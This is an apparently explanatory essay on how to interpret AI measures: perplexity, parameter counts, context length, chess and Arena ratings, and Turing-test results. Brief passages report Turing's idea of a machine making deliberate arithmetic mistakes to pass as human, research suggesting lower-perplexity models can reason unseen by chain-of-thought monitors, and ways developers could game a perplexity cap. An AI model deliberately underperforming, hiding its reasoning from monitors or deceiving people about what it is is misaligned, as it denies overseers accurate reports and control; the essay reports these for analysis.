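Perplexity depends only on the words, but a recognizer also has to deal with sound. ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity* collects results from later speech systems that show how much the sound matters. The word error rate in the last column is the number of mistakes a system makes divided by the number of words spoken.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
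|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Wall Street Journal | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Conversation has about half the perplexity of Wall Street Journal text but twice the error rate. People in conversation use predictable words, but they slur them, interrupt themselves and start again. A formula that ISIP attributes to William Fisher of NIST, the US standards institute, estimates the error rate as −12.37 + 6.48 log₂(perplexity). At the midpoints of the two perplexity ranges, it gives about 33% for conversation, which is close to the real figure, and 38% for the newspaper text, which is more than double the real figure. The formula therefore wrongly ranks the newspaper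 text as the harder task.

Spoken letters are another exception. Systems made twice as many errors on 36 letters and digits as on the 1,000 words of Resource Management, although the letters and digits had a smaller vocabulary and lower perplexity. Many letter names, such as B, D and E, sound alike.

Ueberla, in *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models*, shows how perplexity can mislead, using a vocabulary of four words: "are", "bar", "cookie" and "dinner". One language model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another reverses the order. When someone says "bar", the first model has the better perplexity because it gives that word 0.3 and the other gives it only 0.2. But the first model gives the similar-sounding "are" an even higher probability, so it is more likely to get the word wrong. Accuracy depends on how probable the right word is compared with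 words that sound like it. On thirty test utterances, a measure based on this idea correlated with accuracy slightly better than perplexity did, at up to 0.50 against 0.42 in absolute value. Thirty utterances are too few to establish that the new measure is superior, but the four-word example shows that a model with better perplexity can be worse at recognizing speech.

Vocabulary counts eventually stopped being useful for describing dictation systems. Reddy and colleagues write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that by the late 1990s, users could no longer tell which rare words were in a system's dictionary. Developers counted any missed word as an error, whether or not it was in the dictionary. The main measure of progress became the word error rate, which reflects what matters to a user who wants a letter typed correctly.

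### Parameter counts and context lengths

Parameter counts became the usual way to describe language models around 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Among models built the same way and trained on enough text, those with more parameters generally performed better. But in 2022 the AI laboratory DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with as much computing power as it had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

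Parameter counts have since become harder to interpret because many models now use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Readers need both figures to compare it fairly with a model that uses all its parameters.

Training methods also keep improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from between 2019 and 2025. They found that the better data was worth 12 times as much computing power, and that improvements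 to the models and training recipes were worth 3.7 times as much. A parameter count reflects neither gain, so it is a poor guide to how models from different years compare.

Context length is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Epoch AI, a research group, lists a maximum of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Anthropic's Claude models. These limits are almost equal, but the companies price long requests differently. When a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges double its usual rate for input and one and a half times its usual rate for output, while Anthropic's rates do not depend on length.

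A buyer also can't judge from the maximum input length how well a model uses what it reads. Developers often test this by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it, but if the question repeats words from the sentence, the model can find it by matching them. In early 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a benchmark that removes this shortcut. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model is asked which character has been to Dresden. To answer, it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised maximum. At that length, most of the other models were less than half as accurate as they were on short texts.

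Later in 2025 the software company Chroma tested 18 models, including several newer ones, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying repeated words. These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they show why it is useful to ask for a model's accuracy at several input lengths, on questions it can't answer by matching words.

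### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that all AI developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a token that the model assigns probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. Prediction also draws on many abilities. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for instance, a model must do the multiplication or have memorized the answer.

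The formula is essentially the one from the 1970s, but the purpose is different. Jelinek and colleagues were measuring tasks, so a low perplexity meant an easy one. Pachocki keeps the text fixed and compares models, so a low perplexity means a good predictor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The average of the negative natural logarithms is the log-perplexity, also known as the loss:

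log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average negative natural log of those probabilities is about 1.39, and the perplexity is e to that power, or 4.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. These were base models, which have learned to predict text in pretraining but have not gone through the later stages that teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The effective number of choices per token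 fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

### What falling loss predicts

Models with lower loss are usually more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and wrote that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a finished system's capability depends only partly on pretraining.

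In OpenAI's own data, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). During those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length before answering and became far better at mathematics and programming, a major advance that anyone relying on loss would have missed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from this period, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success.

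In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this blind spot for models whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used each model's release date and its base model's perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was about half as fast (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the leading companies' private models may behave differently.

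For the same reason, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not imply a sevenfold acceleration in capability. The acceleration also may not continue. LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, much of the 2026 drop in loss was catching up. gw treats this as the default explanation, which is reasonable because the fast stretch covers less than a year at one company. A forecaster would be wrong to extend the steeper line for several years as if it were an established trend.

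Loss is also a poor guide to which abilities will appear, something a hospital or a security agency would need to know. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, or close to two effective choices per token. But he adds that he does not know what those capabilities will be and that testers may not be looking for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

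One ability that does seem to follow perplexity closely is working without writing out the reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with a lower base perplexity can do more this way, which would make them harder to supervise by reading their reasoning.

Perplexity measures the probabilities a model gives to the right tokens, not how often it prefers them. Suppose two models each face ten choices between two tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 90% nine times and 0.1% once. The second gives it 60% eight times and 40% twice. The first model prefers the right token more often, nine times against eight, but its perplexity is worse, at 2.2 against 1.8, because of a single overconfident mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) concludes that, in general, a more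 confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its added confidence.

### Comparing perplexity between models

Two models' figures are comparable only if testers measured them on the same text and in the same units. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with a total loss of 1,000, the log-perplexity is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and 0.67 for one that splits it into 1,500. The second model then seems to have passed Pachocki's threshold without predicting any better. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard. The problem can also affect comparisons among OpenAI's own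 models, because the company changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

The choice of text matters as well. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset because they had trained them on different data, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar objection to OpenAI's chart: recent models train on more code, and the test consists of code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because his main estimate hardly changed whether he measured perplexity on web text, on code or on a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. They do not rule it out, because OpenAI's sample is small and its codebase is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

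### What sizes are good for

Despite these weaknesses, sizes have advantages that other headline measures lack. They take little work to obtain. A tester can compute a model's perplexity from some text and the model's probabilities, without writing questions or grading answers. Sizes also have no perfect score at which models bunch together, although nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a given text. And an outsider who has the model can count its parameters or measure its loss on an article published that morning, which the developer cannot have included in the training data.

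Sizes are often most useful for ruling things out. The 1954 translation program could not translate a word missing from its 250 entries, and a model with a limit of 1 million tokens cannot read 3 million at once. Parameter counts also limit which models a machine can run, and Ivanov had to leave out one model because it did not fit on his. A limit that is too small is good evidence that a task is impossible, but a large one shows only that one obstacle is absent.

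Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain perplexity values until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. A company would then benefit from making its model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as training data that raises the measured perplexity and leaves the useful abilities intact. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided that a competent third party checks the training methods and data. They also want other restrictions, since companies could keep improving their models after pretraining. If Ivanov's estimate holds for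 the leading companies, a cap on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

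## Judging a chess rating or other contest ranking

A contest ranking orders systems by their results against one another. Unlike a parameter count, it records what a system achieved, and unlike a staged demonstration, it involves an opponent trying to make the system fail. The best-known example is the chess ranking. For decades, many researchers wrongly expected that a machine at the top of it would be generally intelligent.

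### Why chess seemed to be a test of intelligence

Chess has exact rules and a clear result, but too many possible games for anyone to work through. Strong players are reputed to be clever, and they describe their play as planning and judgement. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

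John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", valued chess for a different reason. He thought it could be an inexpensive way to discover mechanisms of thought. McCarthy (1989) took up a comparison by the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists study this fruit fly because it breeds fast and cheaply, and because what they learn from it applies to other species. A rating doesn't measure whether anyone has discovered a mechanism of thought, and McCarthy complained that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. Funders also had trouble seeing chess as a way to study thought. McCarthy recalled telling a manager at DARPA, the later name of ARPA, that a student's chess program had contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager asked that the student's dissertation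 not acknowledge the agency's support.

Sceptics also made a mistake. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that programs still could not play even amateur chess and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. He argued that good players see at once which part of the board matters and only then count out moves, an ability that programs lacked. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and lost. Dreyfus later protested, with some justice, that he had only described the programs of 1965. He was also right to doubt Simon's forecast, which was off by thirty years. But Mac Hack had beaten him without the ability he considered important. Hofstadter and Dreyfus both assumed that a machine could play strong chess only by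 doing what strong human players do.

### What an Elo rating predicts

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the standard chess rating for the US Chess Federation around 1960. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating Rₒ, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₒ − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, because the formula predicts only the total.

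After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K at 20, a player rated 1700 gains about 5 points by beating a player rated 1500 and drops about 15 by losing. Chess organizations have checked the formula for expected scores against very large numbers of games. It predicts results fairly well, although favourites tend to score slightly less than predicted. The rating therefore has good construct validity as a measure of chess strength.

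The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating has meaning only relative to a pool of players who have met, directly or through shared opponents. Suppose ten beginners form a closed club and all start at 1500. Every point one player gains is lost by another, so the club's average stays at 1500 even if they all become masters. For the same reason, ratings from different organizations do not match. The international federation, FIDE, requires a rating of at least 2500 for the grandmaster title, but *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the median grandmaster's blitz rating on the website Lichess is 2730.

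### Six games against Kasparov

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue played six games in New York against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Newsweek had called the match "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Inverting Elo's formula gives the rating gap that best fits this result. Deep Blue scored 3.5/6, or 0.583 per game, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.583/0.417), or about 58 points in its favour. But the six results have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so their average has a standard error of about 0.15. A 95% interval for Deep Blue's expected score therefore runs from about 0.28 to 0.88, or a gap of about −160 to +350 points. Six games are too few for this method to be precise, but the interval is wide enough that Kasparov could have been the stronger player.

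Kasparov resigned the second game of the match in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw. A draw there would have tied the match 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same. Only more games could have settled who was stronger, but IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine.

Those six games were still good evidence for the weaker claim that a computer could now play chess about as well as the best people in the world. Kasparov's FIDE rating was about 2800, so even at the bottom of the interval Deep Blue would have been playing at about 2640, the level of a strong grandmaster.

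### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue looked ahead through sequences of possible moves and replies and gave the position at the end of each sequence a numerical score. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the move best for itself. A technique called alpha–beta pruning let it skip sequences that could not affect its choice. Suppose it had found that move A would leave it half a pawn ahead, and then found that one reply to move B would win Deep Blue's queen. It could drop B without examining any other replies, because the opponent would choose that reply or a better one.

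Deep Blue's 480 special-purpose chips examined up to 200 million positions a second. It scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, which the engineers had built in and weighted with help from grandmasters. It also had a library of prepared openings.

The search procedure works for any two-player game with known rules and nothing hidden, but Deep Blue's strength also depended on its scoring and chips, which were useful only for chess. The same approach could not produce a strong player even for Go, another board game with simple rules, because a Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good scoring function for the positions. In 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller gave a leading Go program an enormous head start of 29 stones and still won. Most practical tasks are even harder for such a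 search because they have no complete list of legal moves and no exact way to work out the result of each move.

Chess ratings measured chess strength well, but a machine's chess strength did not show that it had general intelligence. The inference was natural because people who are skilled at one demanding task tend to be skilled at others. Deep Blue was built only for chess and could not play draughts or talk about poetry.

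Software mattered a great deal to the machine's success, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the success showed only fast hardware. *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 1991 panel paper, noted that AI researchers lacked appreciation for computer chess and attributed this partly to the success of brute force. In November 2026, GRYOnline.pl's *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena* reported on an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher ran a modern chess program on a 1995 computer. The modern program beat an older one running on a current PC.

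### AlphaZero's more general method

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess but no human games or advice. For each position, a neural network assigned a probability to each possible move and estimated who would win. A search used these outputs to explore promising lines and usually found better moves than the network alone. AlphaZero played games against itself in this way, and the developers trained the network to predict both the search's move choices and the final results. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

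DeepMind used the same procedure for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and in each game AlphaZero beat the strongest program it faced. In the main chess match, against a version of the program Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Elo's formula gives a gap of 52 points for that result, slightly smaller than Deep Blue's 58. But with 1,000 games, the 95% interval is only about 44 to 60 points, so there is little doubt that AlphaZero was stronger.

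The more important difference between Deep Blue and AlphaZero is how easily each could be adapted to another game, which the rating gap doesn't measure. Getting Deep Blue to play Go would have required a new machine, while DeepMind only had to give AlphaZero's learning procedure new rules and train it again. Only the method carried over, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go. The method also needs an easy way to practise and a clear signal of success. Where researchers could provide both, it proved useful well beyond board games, and DeepMind later adapted it to search for faster ways to multiply matrices and for proofs of mathematical statements. In 2017, how AlphaZero learned was therefore a much better guide to what would follow from its success than how strong it was.

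### Language models at the chessboard

Chess became interesting again as a general test with language models, which companies build for many purposes. In August 2025 Google introduced Game Arena, a platform where models play one another, in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. It opened with a knockout exhibition for eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. According to Chessdom, the models received only text, with no tools and no check that their moves were legal. The win showed only that o3 had done best among the eight, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement acknowledging that such models played games "not very well atm".

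*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models play chess. Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won fewer than 1% of their games on average. They lost 72% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move, and under 3% by checkmate. The best reasoning models did much better, so Kolasani and colleagues matched some of them against a chess engine with adjustable strength. At a low reasoning setting, o3 earned a rating of 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

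A year later the ratings were much higher. These are some of the published figures, including two models that researchers had trained specially for chess:

| Model | Type | Rating | Scale | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low reasoning) | general-purpose | 758 | Chess.com | Kolasani and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | general-purpose | 1996 | Lichess Classical | ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
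| GPT-5.6 Sol | general-purpose | 2071 | Lichess | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general-purpose | 2201 | Lichess | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| A version of Llama | chess-trained | 2630 | Stockfish levels | *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) |
| QUEEN | chess-trained | 2697 | Lichess | Bhaskar and colleagues |

Sol's higher rating doesn't establish that it plays better than its successor, Astra. The two ratings come from different opponents, time controls and prompts, and the difference is small. Even the two general-purpose models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested side by side are hard to rank. Gemini leads Sol by 130 points, but each played 32 games, which gives a margin of at least 120 points either way by the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use for confidence intervals.

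A language model's chess rating also depends on how the model receives the position. In the standard setup of Kolasani and colleagues, a model had to request the board and a list of legal moves. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73% against the random player in this setup and 97% when the same information was already in the prompt. Removing the list of legal moves from the standard setup lowered the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%.

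Ordinary games start from the same position and often follow well-known openings, so a rating may also overstate how well a model handles unusual positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained positions common in master games, the second contained positions reached by random legal moves, and the third contained positions with pieces placed on the board at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash chose an illegal move in 0.2% of the first set, 8% of the second and 52% of the third. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking turned off, were 2%, 17% and 72%, although nearly half of the answers counted as illegal were moves in a notation that the software could not read.

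The rules are the same in every position, so a player who had fully mastered them should not break them more often in an odd one. On the mechanistic account of understanding, doing so is evidence against a complete internal model of the game. But these models perform worst at low reasoning settings. When GPT-5 reasoned at moderate length, its average error in the scattered positions fell by 65%, though it was still about 25 times as large as in the common ones. Pleiss and colleagues also had no human players to compare the models with.

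### What a language model's rating says about its other abilities

Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, presents chess as a test of strategic reasoning and long-term planning in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. He contrasts engines that evaluate millions of positions a second with language models, whose written thoughts refer to familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. The argument has some force because, unlike Deep Blue, a model that plays well without special preparation must be using abilities it acquired for other purposes. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' results at chess and on a competitive programming test.

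The argument depends on the lack of special preparation, however, and companies seldom disclose enough for outsiders to check. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher. Specialized training can raise a rating greatly without making a model more capable elsewhere. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting a small language model to a chess network and then training it in repeated rounds, an approach inspired by AlphaZero. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 in seven rounds, although it has only about 4 billion parameters, which they estimate is roughly a thousandth as many as the leading models have. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a model with 25 million parameters that can only solve chess puzzles. It outperformed recent chess-trained language models on beginners' puzzles.

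A model with high general ability can also be mediocre at chess. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ChessBench LLM rates Astra at 1996, with an interval of 1895 to 2096. It rates Gemini 3 Pro at 1963, though that model came out ten months earlier and had scored about 19% on a previous version of the mathematics test. Judged by chess alone, the two models look about equal. A reader who equated chess with intelligence would have greatly overestimated Deep Blue in 1997 and would greatly underestimate Astra in 2026.

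### Ranking chatbots by users' votes

Elo's idea works for any contest between pairs, and since 2023 the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has applied it to conversation. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site first used Elo's updating rule and later changed to the Bradley–Terry model, which calculates the chance of winning with the same kind of curve but fits all the votes together. This suits systems that do not change between contests, because the order of the votes then doesn't matter.

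The resulting scores look like chess ratings, and as with chess ratings, small gaps mean little. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) reports that the top five models in June 2026 had scores from 1504 to 1510. With a gap of 6 points, users would prefer the higher-scoring model in about 509 of every 1,000 decisive votes. Distinguishing that from a coin toss would take about 13,000 direct comparisons.

A chess result also has a definite meaning, because the rules determine who has won. In Arena the voters decide, usually without checking the facts, so the score measures which answers please the site's visitors on the requests they happen to bring. *Does style matter?*, an analysis published by the site's operators in August 2024, added the length and formatting of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, and length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold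 type. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment is imperfect, because an answer is sometimes longer for a good reason.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

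### Choosing the best of many private tests

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had allowed some companies to test many models under false names and publish only the result they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

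To see how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the difference is unsurprising, but a company that could discard the lower score would benefit. If someone entered 27 identical copies with similar margins, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing many different variants, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another.

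The operators, then called LMArena, replied that the simulation was flawed. They compared it to assuming that all basketball players have the same ability and then calling Stephen Curry's shooting record unfair. They argued that if variants really differ, choosing the best one gives users a better model. They added that any company could submit models for testing, and that they published a score only for the model a company released.

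Both sides have a point, because the best of many scores is high partly through luck and partly through real differences between the variants. The operators' reply deals with the real differences. To remove the luck, the site would have to base the published score only on votes cast after the company had chosen a variant. Singh and colleagues proposed the simpler safeguard of publishing every variant's score.

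Even a model whose score has really improved may only have become better at pleasing Arena's voters. Companies receive the requests that Arena users send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When Singh's team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

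## Judging a Turing-test win

A Turing-test result, like an Arena score, records people's choices. In the standard version, the judge questions a person and a machine, and the machine wins if the judge picks it as the human. So what the win rate measures depends on how judges decide.

### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman sit in another room and type answers to an interrogator, who must identify the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then let a machine take the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. Most researchers now use a simpler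 version, in which a machine and a person both claim to be human.

Turing compared two error rates instead of setting a pass mark. For example, if interrogators go wrong in 40% of games between a man and a woman, a machine does well enough when they go wrong in 40% of its games. In the simpler version, judges who can't tell the machine from the person will be wrong about half the time, so researchers usually compare a machine's win rate with 50%.

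The 30% figure that people often quote as the pass mark comes from a forecast, which is separate from the test's criterion. Turing believed that by about 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool at least 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personal version of the game, also separates this prediction from the criterion.

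In 1950, Turing expected interrogators to ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. The error was probably deliberate, because Turing later explains that perfect arithmetic would expose a machine, and that a well-programmed one would hide this ability by making mistakes on purpose to win the game.

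### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that holds a typed conversation by following simple rules. It looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around it and puts some of the pieces into a stored reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits the pattern "you … me", so the program moves "hate" into the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" If it finds no keyword, it gives a stock reply such as "Please go on". In its best-known script ELIZA plays a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world and still keep a patient talking.

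Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The tendency to attribute human qualities such as sympathy or understanding to a simple program became known as the ELIZA effect. A common objection to Turing's test, based on this effect, is that people are too ready to see a mind in a machine to be good judges of one. But the secretary knew that she was typing to a program. Crediting a program with understanding is a different error from mistaking it for a person, and a Turing test measures only the second.

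### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass the Turing test. At an event at the Royal Society in London, it had convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, that it was human. Its developers, led by Vladimir Veselov, had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, writing in a second language.

Kevin Warwick, who organized the event, argued that earlier claims of success came from contests that restricted the topics, while his judges could ask anything. He added that the event involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it and that outsiders had verified the results. The organizers took the five-minute limit and the 30% threshold from Turing's paper.

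The main problem with their case is that the 30% threshold came from a forecast by Turing, who did not propose it as a pass mark. The sample was also small. The program fooled 10 of 30 judges, one more than it needed to reach 30%, and a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 51%.

Critics objected most to the character. Veselov said that the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything. The character also gave judges an innocent explanation for broken grammar, ignorance and abrupt changes of subject, all of which would have counted against an adult native speaker. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it guessed somewhere between two and four, perhaps three. The disguise was within the rules, since Turing allowed the machine any deception it could manage in writing, but it makes the 33% weak evidence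 of what the program could understand. An accurate headline would have reported that a chatbot had met Turing's forecast, fourteen years late, in one small trial.

### A three-party test of language models

Much better evidence came from two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026.

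The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to question both. The judge then decided which was the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Software delayed the AI system's replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away. There were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

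Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, then tested it in new games so that luck in the trial round could not inflate the final results the way it could with private testing on Arena.

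These are the shares of games in which the judge picked the AI system as the human:

| AI system | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

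The test included ELIZA to check whether the judges were trying or just guessing. If they had been guessing, every system would have scored about 50%. ELIZA scored far less, so the judges must have been able to tell at least some machines from people.

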